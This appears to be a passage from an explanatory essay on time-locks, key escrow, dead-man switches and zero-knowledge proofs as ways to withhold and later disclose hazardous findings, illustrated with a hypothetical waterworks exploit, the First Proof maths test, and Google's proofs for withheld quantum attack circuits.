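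In a talk that month, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest joked that he had been "within a factor of two", because the capsule had stayed shut for 20 years instead of 35. But Fabrot's computer wasn't working on the puzzle for most of those 20 years. If someone with his equipment and patience had started in 2010, the capsule might have opened years earlier. If nobody had tried, the puzzle could have stayed unsolved indefinitely, although according to The Register, Rivest had promised to reveal the capsule's contents around 2033 anyway.

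The replacement puzzle needs 2⁵⁶ squarings with a 3,072-bit *n*, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives it an expected life of at least 15 years, whereas Rivest said in his talk that he had aimed for 50. At the second team's speed, solving it would take about 150 years, even if the larger *n* didn't slow the squaring. A regulator would struggle to plan an inspection around any of these figures.

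The difference in speed between solvers is a bigger problem for a hazardous result. The FPGA team was about twenty times as fast as Fabrot, so it could solve a puzzle in about five weeks that would take his PC two years. If Larkfield locked its waterworks report this way, a well-equipped attacker could read it long before the waterworks manager could, and wouldn't have to tell anyone. Rivest and colleagues thought their method best suited to delays of less than a month, and preferred trusted agents wherever the exact date mattered.

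### Keys released on schedule

In one of their designs, the agent makes a pair of keys for every future day and immediately publishes the key in each pair that locks files. Larkfield locks its report with the key for 1 September and posts the locked file online. On 1 September the agent publishes the key that unlocks the file, and everyone can read the report. The agent never receives the report and need not know that it exists. Rivest and colleagues calculated that one key for every day of the next fifty years would take up only about 3.6 megabytes.

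A single agent could lose its keys or sell them early. A network called drand reduces this risk by dividing the job among servers run by separate organisations. At regular intervals, the servers jointly sign the number of the current round. Software called tlock can lock a file so that the signature on a chosen future round opens it. Signing requires a minimum number of servers, so one dishonest operator can't open a file early, and the file can still be opened on time if one server fails.

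If too few servers are running when the round arrives, the file stays locked, and if the network closes for good, the file may never open. A developer who wanted a ten-year lock would need the network to last much longer than WIPO PROOF, the United Nations timestamping service, which issued tokens for less than two years. If enough operators collude, they can compute future signatures and read whatever people have locked to them, without outsiders seeing anything unusual.

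Until the key appears, observers cannot tell whether the locked file contains a report. Rivest and colleagues warned that the message "could be junk", although they added that it is possible in principle, if difficult, to prove some things about a message without revealing it. Brackwell, which never ran a waterworks test, could lock a file of random characters and appear credible for six months, until the key appeared in September. With a plain hash, it could avoid exposure indefinitely because nothing would force it to reveal the file.

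### Splitting a key among five holders

Key escrow means leaving a key with other people, who release it under agreed conditions. In 1979 Adi Shamir, later a co-inventor of the time-lock puzzle, published a way to split a key. With his method, Larkfield can give shares of the key to five holders so that any three can recover it and any two learn nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 20 and all the arithmetic is modulo 31. Larkfield picks two random numbers, here 6 and 3, and forms the quadratic

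*f*(*x*) = 20 + 6*x* + 3*x*² (mod 31)

It gives *f*(1) to the first holder, *f*(2) to the second, and so on. The five shares are 29, 13, 3, 30 and 1. Three points determine a quadratic, and the key is its value at zero. For the first three holders this works out as

key = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 87 − 39 + 3 = 51

which leaves 20 modulo 31. Holders three, four and five would use different multipliers:

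key = 10*f*(3) − 15*f*(4) + 6*f*(5) = 30 − 450 + 6 = −414

which also leaves 20, because −414 is 20 minus fourteen 31s.

If the first two holders combine their shares, they learn only that the key is 17 plus the third holder's share. That share could be any number from 0 to 30, so all 31 possible keys remain equally likely. A real system uses the same method with a prime number that is larger than any key and far too large for anyone to try every possibility.

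Larkfield still has to choose the threshold. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of losing its share before the release, independently of the others. With a single custodian, the chance of losing the key is 10%. If any three of five holders can recover it, the key is lost only if three or more lose their shares, which has about a 0.9% chance. If each holder also has an independent 10% chance of leaking its share, the chance that enough shares leak to recover the key is also about 0.9%. Requiring all five shares would make a leak of the key very unlikely but raise the chance of losing it to 41%. Requiring only two would nearly eliminate the risk of loss but leave about an 8% chance that enough shares leak.

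These figures are too optimistic if the holders can fail together. Five law firms might keep their shares with the same cloud company, or one court might have authority over all of them. A court could order holders in its country to hand over their shares early, or forbid them to release anything. With a threshold of three, two holders can neither open the report nor stop the other three from opening it, so Larkfield should put no more than two in any one country. It could choose its national regulator, a university, a waterworks association and two institutes abroad, but the first three would be a poor combination if they were all in the same country, even though they have different interests.

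Key holders can use cryptographic methods to confirm that their shares fit together, but, as Rivest and colleagues noted, a correctly shared key can still unlock a worthless message. If one holder reads the report before accepting a share, the others have some assurance that the report exists, but one more person can then leak it.

### Release when the owner falls silent

A dead-man switch releases a secret when its owner stops sending a signal. Larkfield might send its five holders a signed message every month and tell them to publish their shares if a message is two weeks late. People who fear arrest or murder can use one to deter their enemies, since silencing them would release the documents their enemies want to hide.

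A dead-man switch still needs someone to notice when its owner goes silent. *Time-lock encryption*, an essay that discusses WikiLeaks and its encrypted files, says that relying on a keyholder is fine for anyone who trusts that person completely, but that it is hard to imagine how mathematics could detect an assassination and decrypt files in response. A computer can check for a missing message, but it can't tell whether the owner was murdered or forgot a password. An enemy can also keep the switch from triggering by forcing the owner to continue sending the signal, or by stealing the signing key and sending the signal himself.

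The deterrent works poorly for a hazardous result. WikiLeaks' opponents would want its files to stay secret, but an attacker who wants Larkfield's method would want the report released, and could trigger the release by knocking the company offline for six weeks. Bankruptcy could also trigger it, when Larkfield had no staff left to warn the waterworks.

### Encrypted answers to mathematical questions

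A public promise to open a commitment soon can be enough when the contents are harmless. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own work in *First Proof* to test whether AI systems could solve research-level mathematics without help. They posted encrypted answers online and promised to release them on 13 February, which they did. The encryption prevented the AI systems from looking up the answers, and the deadline was close enough for everyone to remember it. But the release depended on the researchers, who could have missed the date, though doing so would have done some harm to their reputations.

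The encryption could protect only the file. Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, one of the authors, already contained a sketch of the first proof. A proof nearly identical to the ninth also existed. The AI systems that the authors tested failed to fill the gaps in Hairer's sketch but solved the ninth and tenth problems. A developer withholding a dangerous method would have a similar problem if an employee had described half of it in a talk the year before.

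OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and at first thought its attempt at the second was probably correct. It changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

The organisers relied less on encryption in the next round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they ran four AI systems on their own cloud account before publishing the problems, and recruited 30 mathematicians to judge the results. An expert had checked each human solution beforehand. For the third batch, the organisers released the solutions after referees had evaluated five systems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The organisers could wait until then because a delay wouldn't hurt anyone.

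Ramanujan Machine (2026) kept the encryption for a similar contest that July and added a public list of entries, with a name, a SHA-256 hash and an arrival time for each. The list reveals none of the mathematics, but it shows that one contestant sent two files twice and that the last entry arrived almost three minutes after the deadline. It may be incomplete, since the organisers also accepted entries by email.

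### Opening a hazardous report on a date or a condition

An early release in First Proof could at worst have spoiled a test, but an early release of Larkfield's report could help attackers. Suppose the company locks the report until 1 September because the software's makers promise a fix by August. The makers deliver on time, but forty towns can't install the update until they drain their tanks in winter. The lock still opens on 1 September, and attackers can then read the method. Larkfield can't recall the encrypted file, because anyone may have kept a copy. By contrast, a researcher who sets a disclosure deadline for a software flaw can extend it.

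A result can also become more dangerous while it is under seal, so choosing a later date doesn't solve the problem. The 1939 letter from Joliot's team became more dangerous in this way, and a one-year lock would have opened it in occupied Paris.

Larkfield could instead tie the release to a condition, such as every waterworks having installed the update. Somebody would then have to decide whether the condition had been met. The five holders could do this, refusing to combine their shares until three of them were satisfied. This would also let them delay a release that had become more dangerous. But they would need reports from every town, and perhaps the document itself, to know whether the update stopped the method. They would also have to decide what to do if a town never installed it.

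The holders have an incentive to delay. If they release the report and someone uses it to attack a waterworks, people will blame them, but few will notice if they wait another year. Larkfield may also encourage them to wait if the report embarrasses it. The holders could publish their reasons every time they refuse, but if the reasons were detailed enough to check, an attacker might learn from them which towns were still exposed.

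## Zero-knowledge proofs of a working software exploit

A zero-knowledge proof convinces other people that a secret has a stated property without revealing the secret. A hash alone doesn't show whether a file contains an exploit (an input that makes a program do something its designers meant to prevent) or random letters. With a zero-knowledge proof, a researcher can show that a secret input exploits a particular program without ever having to reveal the input.

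### Forty coin tosses

Suppose Larkfield claims to know a secret number *x* for which 5ˣ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The secret is 6. Anyone could find it by trying 22 possibilities, but if the prime were hundreds of digits long instead of 23, nobody knows how an ordinary computer could feasibly work back from the remainder to *x*. Larkfield, the prover, convinces a journalist, the verifier, in rounds:

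1. Larkfield picks a random number *r*, say 15, and sends her the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19.
2. She tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, Larkfield reveals *r*, and she checks that 5¹⁵ gives 19. If it lands tails, Larkfield reveals *r* + *x*, which is 21, and she checks that 5²¹ gives the same remainder as 19 × 8. Both give 14.

The powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps, so Larkfield subtracts 22 from any sum above 21.

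Brackwell, which doesn't know *x*, can prepare for heads or tails but not both. To prepare for heads, it picks *r* honestly, but then it can't work out *r* + *x*. To prepare for tails, it picks its final answer first, say 10, and works backwards to 4, the opening number that will pass the check. It then has no *r* to reveal if the coin lands heads. Brackwell passes each round with probability 1/2, so it passes all forty about once in 1.1 trillion attempts.

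*Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) lists three properties that a zero-knowledge proof needs. Completeness means the verifier accepts true statements, not that the record is complete. Soundness means she rejects false statements, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means she learns nothing about the secret. In the example, she sees either a random number or *x* plus a random number she doesn't know. Someone who knew the coin tosses in advance could prepare for each one and write an equally convincing transcript without knowing *x*, so the transcript can't contain any information about *x*.

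Soundness alone would show only that a suitable *x* exists, which is already certain because every remainder from 1 to 22 is a power of 5. Larkfield needs a proof of knowledge, which shows that the prover has the secret. Anyone who could answer both heads and tails for the same opening number could find *x* by subtracting one answer from the other (21 − 15 = 6). Likewise, some file almost certainly matches any given SHA-256 value, so a proof that one exists would be useless.

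A recording of the tosses wouldn't convince anyone else, because the journalist and Larkfield could have agreed on them beforehand. To make a proof that anyone can check, the prover replaces the coin with a hash of the claim and all the opening numbers, and reads heads and tails from the hash's bits. Forty rounds are then too few, because Brackwell can keep trying in private until the hash suits it. At a billion attempts a second, that would take about 18 minutes on average. With 128 rounds, it would take about ten trillion years even at a billion billion attempts a second.

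### From a program to a proof

Augot, in *Zero-knowledge proofs of software vulnerabilities*, a student project at the École polytechnique, words the claim for a bug hunter as "I know a software vulnerability in such and such software, here are its effects." A proof system needs something more exact: "I know an input that drives this program into this forbidden state." If *P* is the program, *w* the secret input and *T* the number of steps, the prover shows that it knows a *w* for which

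*B*(*P*, *w*, *T*) = 1

where *B* is the predicate, a test that gives 1 if running *P* on *w* reaches the forbidden state within *T* steps, and 0 otherwise. *P*, *B* and *T* are public.

Suppose a researcher has found a way to make a waterworks controller open its valves without a password.

1. She fixes the program by publishing the hash of the exact version that she can break.
2. She writes the predicate: at some step, the controller sends the "open valve" command while nobody is logged in.
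3. She runs the program on her secret input in an emulator, which is software that imitates the controller's processor. The emulator records a trace of every instruction, stored value and use of memory.
4. She encodes the trace as constraints, which are equations that hold only if the processor would really have behaved that way and the predicate is met.
5. She uses a proof system to show that she knows values that satisfy all the equations.
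6. The waterworks manager runs a program that checks the proof against the public software and predicate. He never sees the trace.

The fourth step is the least familiar. Proof systems work on equations, so, as *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) explains, someone has to translate ordinary operations such as comparisons. The equation *b*(1 − *b*) = 0, for example, forces *b* to be 0 or 1. If *b* records whether someone is logged in, and the program should go to instruction 50 if so and 70 if not, the number of the next instruction must equal 50*b* + 70(1 − *b*). The predicate becomes an equation too. Let *f*ᵢ be 1 if the forbidden event happens at step *i*, and 0 otherwise. Then

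(1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*_T) = 0

holds only if the event happens at least once.

Checking each step separately would still let a cheat invent the contents of the computer's memory. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, prevent this with two lists of every time the program read or wrote memory. One list is in the order of execution. The other is sorted by address, which makes it easy to check that each read returns the last value written there. The prover then has to show that both lists have the same entries. It treats the entries as numbers *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on in one list and *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on in the other, and tests whether

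(*A*₁ − *x*)(*A*₂ − *x*) … = (*B*₁ − *x*)(*B*₂ − *x*) …

for a random *x*, modulo a large prime. For the lists 3, 5 and 5, 3, the two sides agree whatever *x* is. For 3, 5 and 2, 7, they are *x*² − 8*x* + 15 and *x*² − 9*x* + 14, which agree only if *x* is −1, so a random choice would almost certainly expose the difference.

### Cheesecloth and the smart lock

DARPA, the American military research agency, paid for two of the main early systems through its SIEVE programme (Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation). Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020) announced one of them, a four-year project with Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University. The research company Galois built the other, Cheesecloth. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) reported that teams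 led by the two companies could prove that software was exploitable without revealing the critical details.

Cheesecloth translates programs written in C, C++ or Rust into statements that a proof system can handle. Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth* (2024) describes tests on already public flaws in programs including GRIT, FFmpeg and OpenSSL. GRIT, the smallest program tested, converts images for the Game Boy Advance. FFmpeg plays and converts video, and browsers such as Chrome and Firefox use it. OpenSSL encrypts internet traffic. Heartbleed, a flaw found in OpenSSL in 2014, exposed passwords and keys held in servers' memory.

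| Program | What the proof showed | Steps executed | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | A memory error | 5,000 | 2 min 42 s | 416 MB |
| FFmpeg | A memory error | 79,000 | 1 h 10 min | 10 GB |
| OpenSSL | A leak of another user's data | 1.3 million | 23 h 41 min | 203 GB |

The developers also quote about 37 hours and 460 GB for OpenSSL, apparently from an earlier version. Even the faster figure works out to only about 15 steps a second on a 128-core server. The prover and verifier had to be online at the same time, so a second verifier would have needed a separate session.

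The OpenSSL predicate was hard to write because a leak doesn't show up in any one state of the processor. If a server sends out the word "tulip", nothing in the word shows whether it was somebody's password. One solution is to run the program twice with different passwords and see whether the attacker receives different output. Cheesecloth instead labels each password with the connection it belongs to, follows the labels as the program copies data, and reports a leak if labelled data goes out on a different connection. This made the set of constraints 30.6% smaller than running the program twice did. The rules for copying labels had to be strict because a proof of a flaw has to show that the program does leak, while many security tools only warn that it may.

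Green and colleagues worked from compiled programs, so they didn't need the source code, which companies often keep private. They modelled the MSP430, a small processor common in low-power devices, and tested their system on Microcorruption, a free set of hacking exercises about a smart lock. Every exercise used the same predicate, that at some step the program calls the function that unlocks the door. Their software proved 216 instructions a second, and each instruction added 119 kilobytes to the proof, so the proof for a solution that ran for 50,823 instructions was about 6 gigabytes. Unlike with the Cheesecloth sessions, anyone could usually check these proofs later without the prover taking part.

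Green and colleagues argued that proving a bug in source code is not enough, because compilers automatically block some errors and many of the rest never give an attacker anything useful. A memory error in FFmpeg is evidence that something is wrong, but it isn't the harm itself, as an open lock is. Their predicate covers only processor states, so it can't express a leak like Heartbleed. The waterworks manager would learn more from their kind of proof, because he cares whether the valve opens.

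*Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability* (2021), an earlier presentation of the same work, explains that proving time and proof size grow in proportion to the length of the run. A laptop can execute a billion instructions in about a second, but proving them at 216 a second would take 54 days and fill 119 terabytes. Galois wanted to prove that an attacker could overload a program by keeping it busy for 10 trillion cycles. One of its engineers estimated that a direct proof would take tens or even hundreds of years, so his team was working on symbolic execution, which summarises many steps in one formula instead of proving each one.

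### Zero-knowledge virtual machines

Designing constraints for one processor, as Green's team did, takes specialists a long time. With a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), specialists do most of this work once and everyone can reuse it. zkSecurity explains that a user writes a program in an ordinary language such as Rust, compiles it to a standard instruction set, and gets a short proof that it ran and produced a given output. Anyone can check the proof with little computation, without running the program again.

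Trail of Bits describes a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. If the total is 5, a verifier knows that the program ran correctly but can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3, 1 and 4, or even 6 and 4,294,967,295, since the program uses 32-bit numbers that wrap around to zero. To prove an exploit, the researcher writes a program that runs the target software on her secret input and outputs whether the forbidden state occurred.

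A prototype called zkPoEX, which won a prize at the ETHDenver hackathon, produces these proofs for exploits of smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can hold and pay out money. According to *Revolutionizing DeFi Security* by RISC Zero, the company whose zkVM the prototype used, the public inputs include the state of the relevant accounts, while the attacker's instructions and code stay secret. The output includes the fall in the target's balance and a hash of the secret inputs. A proof took about four minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory on a laptop chip, but the developers had to shorten their demonstration attack to reach those figures.

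Smart contracts suit this kind of proof because the program and its data are already public and a missing balance is easy to define. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025), a paper about zkVMs for the Ethereum blockchain, claims that a valid proof guarantees the attack would work if replayed on the real chain. That holds only while the accounts stay as they were in the proof. For example, the attack would steal nothing if the owner had since emptied the contract.

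The verifier has to trust more software than he would with a hash. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* treats every stage of a zkVM as a separate trust assumption, and researchers have found serious mistakes in these machines:

- Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, tested six zkVMs and found eleven bugs in three of them. One, in RISC Zero's machine, earned a $50,000 bounty even though auditors had already examined the code.
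- OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) showed that six proof systems would accept false claims, including a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, because the hash that replaces the coin tosses left out some of the values it should have covered. The developers fixed all six between October 2025 and March 2026.
- *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reported 14 more soundness flaws, which the developers have also fixed.

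A verifier who holds an old proof should check whether anyone has since found a soundness flaw in the zkVM version that made it. If so, he can ask for a new proof made with the corrected version, which an honest prover can supply if she still has the input. Mistakes in the checking program written on top of a zkVM matter just as much. Trail of Bits used such mistakes to forge a version of Google's proof about quantum circuits. Exploit proofs seem especially exposed to this kind of cheating because the people who make them are good at finding software flaws.

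### Proofs in bug bounties

*Cheesecloth* (2023) describes a dilemma for researchers who find a software flaw. Publishing it endangers users, but if they tell only the vendor, the vendor may ignore it. When a company pays bounties for such reports, as many do, it also worries that the researcher is exaggerating, and the researcher worries that the company will cut the reward after seeing the exploit.

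Researchers often send a video of their exploit doing something harmless that should be impossible, such as opening the calculator on somebody else's computer, but videos are easy to fake. Green and colleagues suggest that the researcher send a zero-knowledge proof instead. The company checks the proof, agrees a reward and puts the money in escrow until the exploit arrives. A hash of the secret input, as in zkPoEX, would let the escrow agent confirm that the researcher delivered the same exploit she proved. If the company offers no bounty, she can post the proof publicly to warn its customers. She can do the same for old software that nobody maintains, where a warning may be the only help users get.

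In April 2026, Trail of Bits described the use of zero-knowledge proofs in vulnerability disclosure as "still new". *Orchid Mantis* (2026), an experimental tool by a developer who goes by "unprovable", combines a zkVM proof with a drand time-lock and a public log, so that the exploit becomes public on a set date. This combination would prevent a researcher from time-locking a junk file, but the exploit could still become public before a fix is available.

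Criminals could also use exploit proofs, because buyers on illegal markets have as much reason to distrust sellers as bounty managers do. Green and colleagues accept that proofs would make these markets more trustworthy, but argue that the markets would also be easier to monitor and that attackers would gain no new technical ability. They are right about technical ability, but distrust presumably prevents some sales, and a proof would remove it.

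### What a proof gives away and what it leaves out

A zero-knowledge proof hides the secret input, but the claim it proves is public. In the proof for Heartbleed, the verifier learned the version of OpenSSL, that it could leak one user's data to another, and upper limits on the running time and the length of the malicious request. The proof did not directly reveal which function was at fault. A researcher can hide the real running time by adding idle steps, though this makes the proof larger. She could save time by covering only a small part of the program in the proof, but that would show attackers where to look. Even learning that a flaw exists could help attackers, because they would know that a search could succeed.

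A valid proof can be "semantically meaningless", as Green and colleagues put it, if its predicate is badly chosen, so anyone relying on the proof has to read the predicate closely. If the waterworks predicate required only that a valve open, the researcher could satisfy it with a recording of an operator logging in and opening one. If she could choose the stored password as part of her secret input, she could simply log in. The zkPoEX developers guarded against a similar problem by requiring the attacker, the target and the caller to have different addresses.

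The proof also covers only the setup the researcher modelled. A real waterworks might keep its controller behind a firewall, or have a mechanical stop on the valve that no software can override. Green's method leaves out attacks that depend on the physical behaviour of memory chips or on hidden details of how a processor works, so the absence of a proof doesn't show that a system is safe.

A single proof also doesn't show that an exploit works reliably. As a defense, some devices randomly rearrange their memory each time they start. If the arrangement depends on a 16-bit random number, there are 65,536 possibilities, and an exploit that works for only one of them will nearly always fail in practice. But a researcher working alone could keep trying until that number came up, then publish a proof of the one success. To prevent this, Green and colleagues have her commit to her input before the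 verifier chooses the random number. Even then, the exploit may not work every time.

A valid proof doesn't show that its secret is new. The Cheesecloth team's proof for Heartbleed used an already published exploit as its secret input, years after OpenSSL's developers had fixed the flaw. The proof was valid even though the exploit added almost no danger. The verifier would have to check separately whether the flaw was already known and whether anyone still ran the affected version.

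Larkfield could prove that it knows an input that opens the valves, which would give the manager a good reason to call the software's makers. But Larkfield's announcement was about what its model could do, and the proof would be just as valid if a human employee had found the input.

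## Google's proof that it holds unpublished quantum attack circuits

In March 2026, Google Quantum AI and its co-authors announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with fewer computing resources than earlier methods. They published the resources the attack would need but withheld the circuits, the lists of operations the computer would carry out. To show that they had the circuits, they published zero-knowledge proofs. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) noted that earlier proofs of this kind seemed to cover only flaws that were already public, such as Heartbleed, while theirs covered a new attack.

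A Bitcoin owner's private key is a secret number *k*. Software computes the public key by adding together *k* copies of a fixed point on a curve. Point addition is the rule for combining two points on the curve into a third. Repeated doubling reduces the work to a few hundred additions, but an ordinary computer would need about 2¹²⁸ additions to work back from the public key to *k*. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would let a large enough quantum computer find *k* quickly by performing each point addition on many points at once.

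A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit and can hold a combination of 0 and 1. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Toffoli gates are slow to carry out reliably, so designers count them to estimate how long an attack would take. Google said the whole attack would need 1,200 qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The fastest earlier design, from 2023, needed about 200 million gates and more than twice as many qubits.

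### Why Google withheld the circuits

The same team had published its earlier circuits in full, including some for attacking RSA, another widely used cryptosystem. Craig Gidney found the new improvement about a year before the announcement and had planned to publish it in full too. He writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that he met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing" and that the proofs were a compromise. He thought it was possible but unlikely that a quantum computer would be able to break cryptography within years. If one did arrive that soon, some companies would still be using the old cryptography, and published circuits might help attackers more than defenders.

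Babbush and colleagues compared their decision with the usual practice for software flaws, in which researchers keep the details secret until the vendor has had time to fix them. The wait is normally a few months, but it is often longer when a flaw is hard to fix. In this case, the fix is for users to move to new cryptography that quantum computers aren't expected to break. Google's own target for moving is 2029. Some coins may never move because their owners have abandoned them or lost the keys, and Babbush and colleagues estimated that up to 2.3 million dormant bitcoins could be vulnerable.

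Google's researchers published their estimate of the quantum computing resources an attack would need because people who thought it needed more might see no hurry to switch to quantum-resistant cryptography. They added the proofs because an unsupported estimate could itself damage confidence in a cryptocurrency. Babbush and Neven said that Google had also consulted the U.S. government, and they urged other research teams to disclose such results in the same way.

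### What the proofs show

Each proof covers one circuit for a single point addition on secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. The first shows that Google has a circuit that gives the right answer on 9,024 pseudo-random inputs and uses at most 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million total operations. The second shows the same for a circuit that uses at most 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million Toffoli gates and 17 million total operations.

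To make each proof, Google ran a checking program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, with the circuit as the secret input. The program did four things:

1. It computed the circuit's SHA-256 hash and made the hash public.
2. It used the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 pairs of points to add.
3. It simulated the circuit on every pair and checked the answers.
4. It checked that the circuit stayed within the stated limits.

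An ordinary computer can simulate these circuits because they use only a restricted set of quantum operations. The Toffoli figure is an average over the tests because the circuit skips some gates depending on the results of earlier measurements.

The hash also makes the proof a commitment, which Google could open by releasing the circuit. In the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, a reader asked how anyone could know that the hash belonged to the circuit Google described. Gidney replied that the proof shows this too, because the program hashes the same circuit it tests.

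The hashes changed between the first and second versions of the paper because Google first hashed the program's internal copy of each circuit and later hashed the circuit file. Babbush and colleagues say that the circuits did not change, but nobody outside Google can confirm this until the company releases them.

The proofs also reveal a little about the method, namely that the circuits carry out ordinary reversible arithmetic. Babbush and colleagues explain in the paper that the full attack would handle the key in blocks using lookup tables. They judged that this would not surprise an adversary, because other recent designs used the same approach.

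### What 9,024 tests can rule out

Random tests can't show that a circuit is always right. If it gives the wrong answer on a fraction *e* of all inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests is (1 − *e*)⁹⁰²⁴.

| Share of inputs that give a wrong answer | Chance of passing all 9,024 tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 2⁻¹³¹ |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.01% | about 41% |

Babbush and colleagues chose the number of tests to give 128 bits of security for the claim that a circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs, meaning that a less accurate circuit would pass with a probability below 2⁻¹²⁸. For that level of security, 8,828 tests would have been just enough.

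They needed such a small probability because the circuit determines its own tests, so a cheat can keep trying in private, as with the hashed coin tosses. Adding a few operations that cancel out changes the circuit's bytes and gives it a new set of tests. Retrying this way is hopeless at an error rate of 1%, but at 0.1% it would take only about 8,300 attempts.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later open contest to build point-addition circuits that use fewer resources, which used the same kind of test. Entrants could save gates by letting a circuit fail on rare inputs, then search for a version whose tests happened to miss the failures. In 19 of 400 accepted changes, such a search was the main or only contribution. There is no sign that Google did this, but its proofs would look the same if it had.

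Shor's algorithm can tolerate some errors. According to Babbush and colleagues, if 1% of the points end up in the wrong place, the attack fails at most 1% of the time. But the attack uses 28 point additions, and *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, an essay by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, objected that Babbush and colleagues did not work out how errors accumulate over them. Adding up 1% for each addition gives a failure rate of at most 28%, so an attacker would have to run the attack at most about 1.4 times on average. Long and colleagues used the same calculation for their own circuits but warned that it was only illustrative.

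### From one point addition to a stolen key

The proofs don't cover the full attack, whose cost Babbush and colleagues calculated from the cost of one addition. Shor's algorithm works with two 256-bit numbers, which would need one addition per bit, or 512 in total. Handling 16 bits at a time with a lookup table reduces this to 32. The first addition can be a plain lookup, and an ordinary computer can make up for the last three, which leaves 28. Looking up values for each addition costs 3 × 2¹⁶ = 196,608 more Toffoli gates, so the circuit with fewer qubits needs

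(2,700,000 + 196,608) × 28 ≈ 81 million gates.

It also needs 16 more qubits, for a total of 1,191. The other circuit comes to about 64 million gates and 1,441 qubits. Google's published figures for both circuits are slightly higher.

These are logical qubits, and the machine would have to build each one from hundreds of unreliable physical qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, assuming that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong and that each physical qubit connects to four neighbours. They also assumed 10 microseconds per Toffoli gate plus a 50% overhead, so 70 million gates would take about 18 minutes. A machine could do half the work before it had the victim's public key, so the theft itself would take about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect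 a payment before it went through.

Symbolic Software accepted the step from one addition to the whole algorithm as reasonable, but pointed out that the proof wouldn't reveal a mistake in that step. The hardware figures are less certain. Small quantum computers have reached error rates close to the one Google assumed, but nobody has shown that a machine with 500,000 qubits could do the same.

### The forged proof

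Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof for a circuit that appeared to beat both of Google's. The circuit supposedly used 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's verification software accepted the proof, although no quantum computer could have run the circuit.

Keegan Ryan, who made the forgery, had found that the checking program didn't fully validate its secret input. Each operation in a circuit file has a code number that tells the program what to do. The program didn't check that this number was valid, and Ryan found invalid numbers that made it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also didn't check that a gate's two inputs and its output were different qubits. By using the same qubit for all three, Ryan could reset it to zero, which breaks the rule that quantum gates must be reversible. He could then build his circuit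 much like an ordinary computer program.

Ryan still had to find a more compact way to do division, because his first working version used 1,288 qubits, 113 more than the smaller of Google's circuits. The finished circuit used almost six million Toffoli gates, but he reported zero. That made the forgery obvious to any expert, but Ryan could have chosen any number. If he had claimed two million, the proof would have looked like a modest advance.

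Ryan thought the programmers had presumably left out the checks to save time, since every extra step makes a proof slower to produce. But the prover supplies the secret input and has a motive to cheat, so the program should have treated all of it as suspect.

Google patched the code. The 17 April version of the paper gives a different verification key from the one the forgery matched, which means its proofs come from a different version of the checking program. Trail of Bits said that Google's scientific claims were unaffected, because the flaws let an invalid circuit pass but didn't make Google's circuits invalid. Before the patch, however, someone with only the proof could not have told whether the prover was honest. Ryan found the flaws only because Google had published the checking program and clear instructions for using it.

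The final, compact form of the patched proofs relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer powerful enough to carry out the attack could also forge one. Anyone who checks the proofs after such a computer exists will also need evidence that Google published them before then.

### Schrottenloher's circuits

On 1 June, about two months after the announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits that use slightly more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) explains how they work and links to the code. It also gives a version that works for curves over any prime but uses about 50% more gates.

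| Point-addition circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Design published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| Long and colleagues, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

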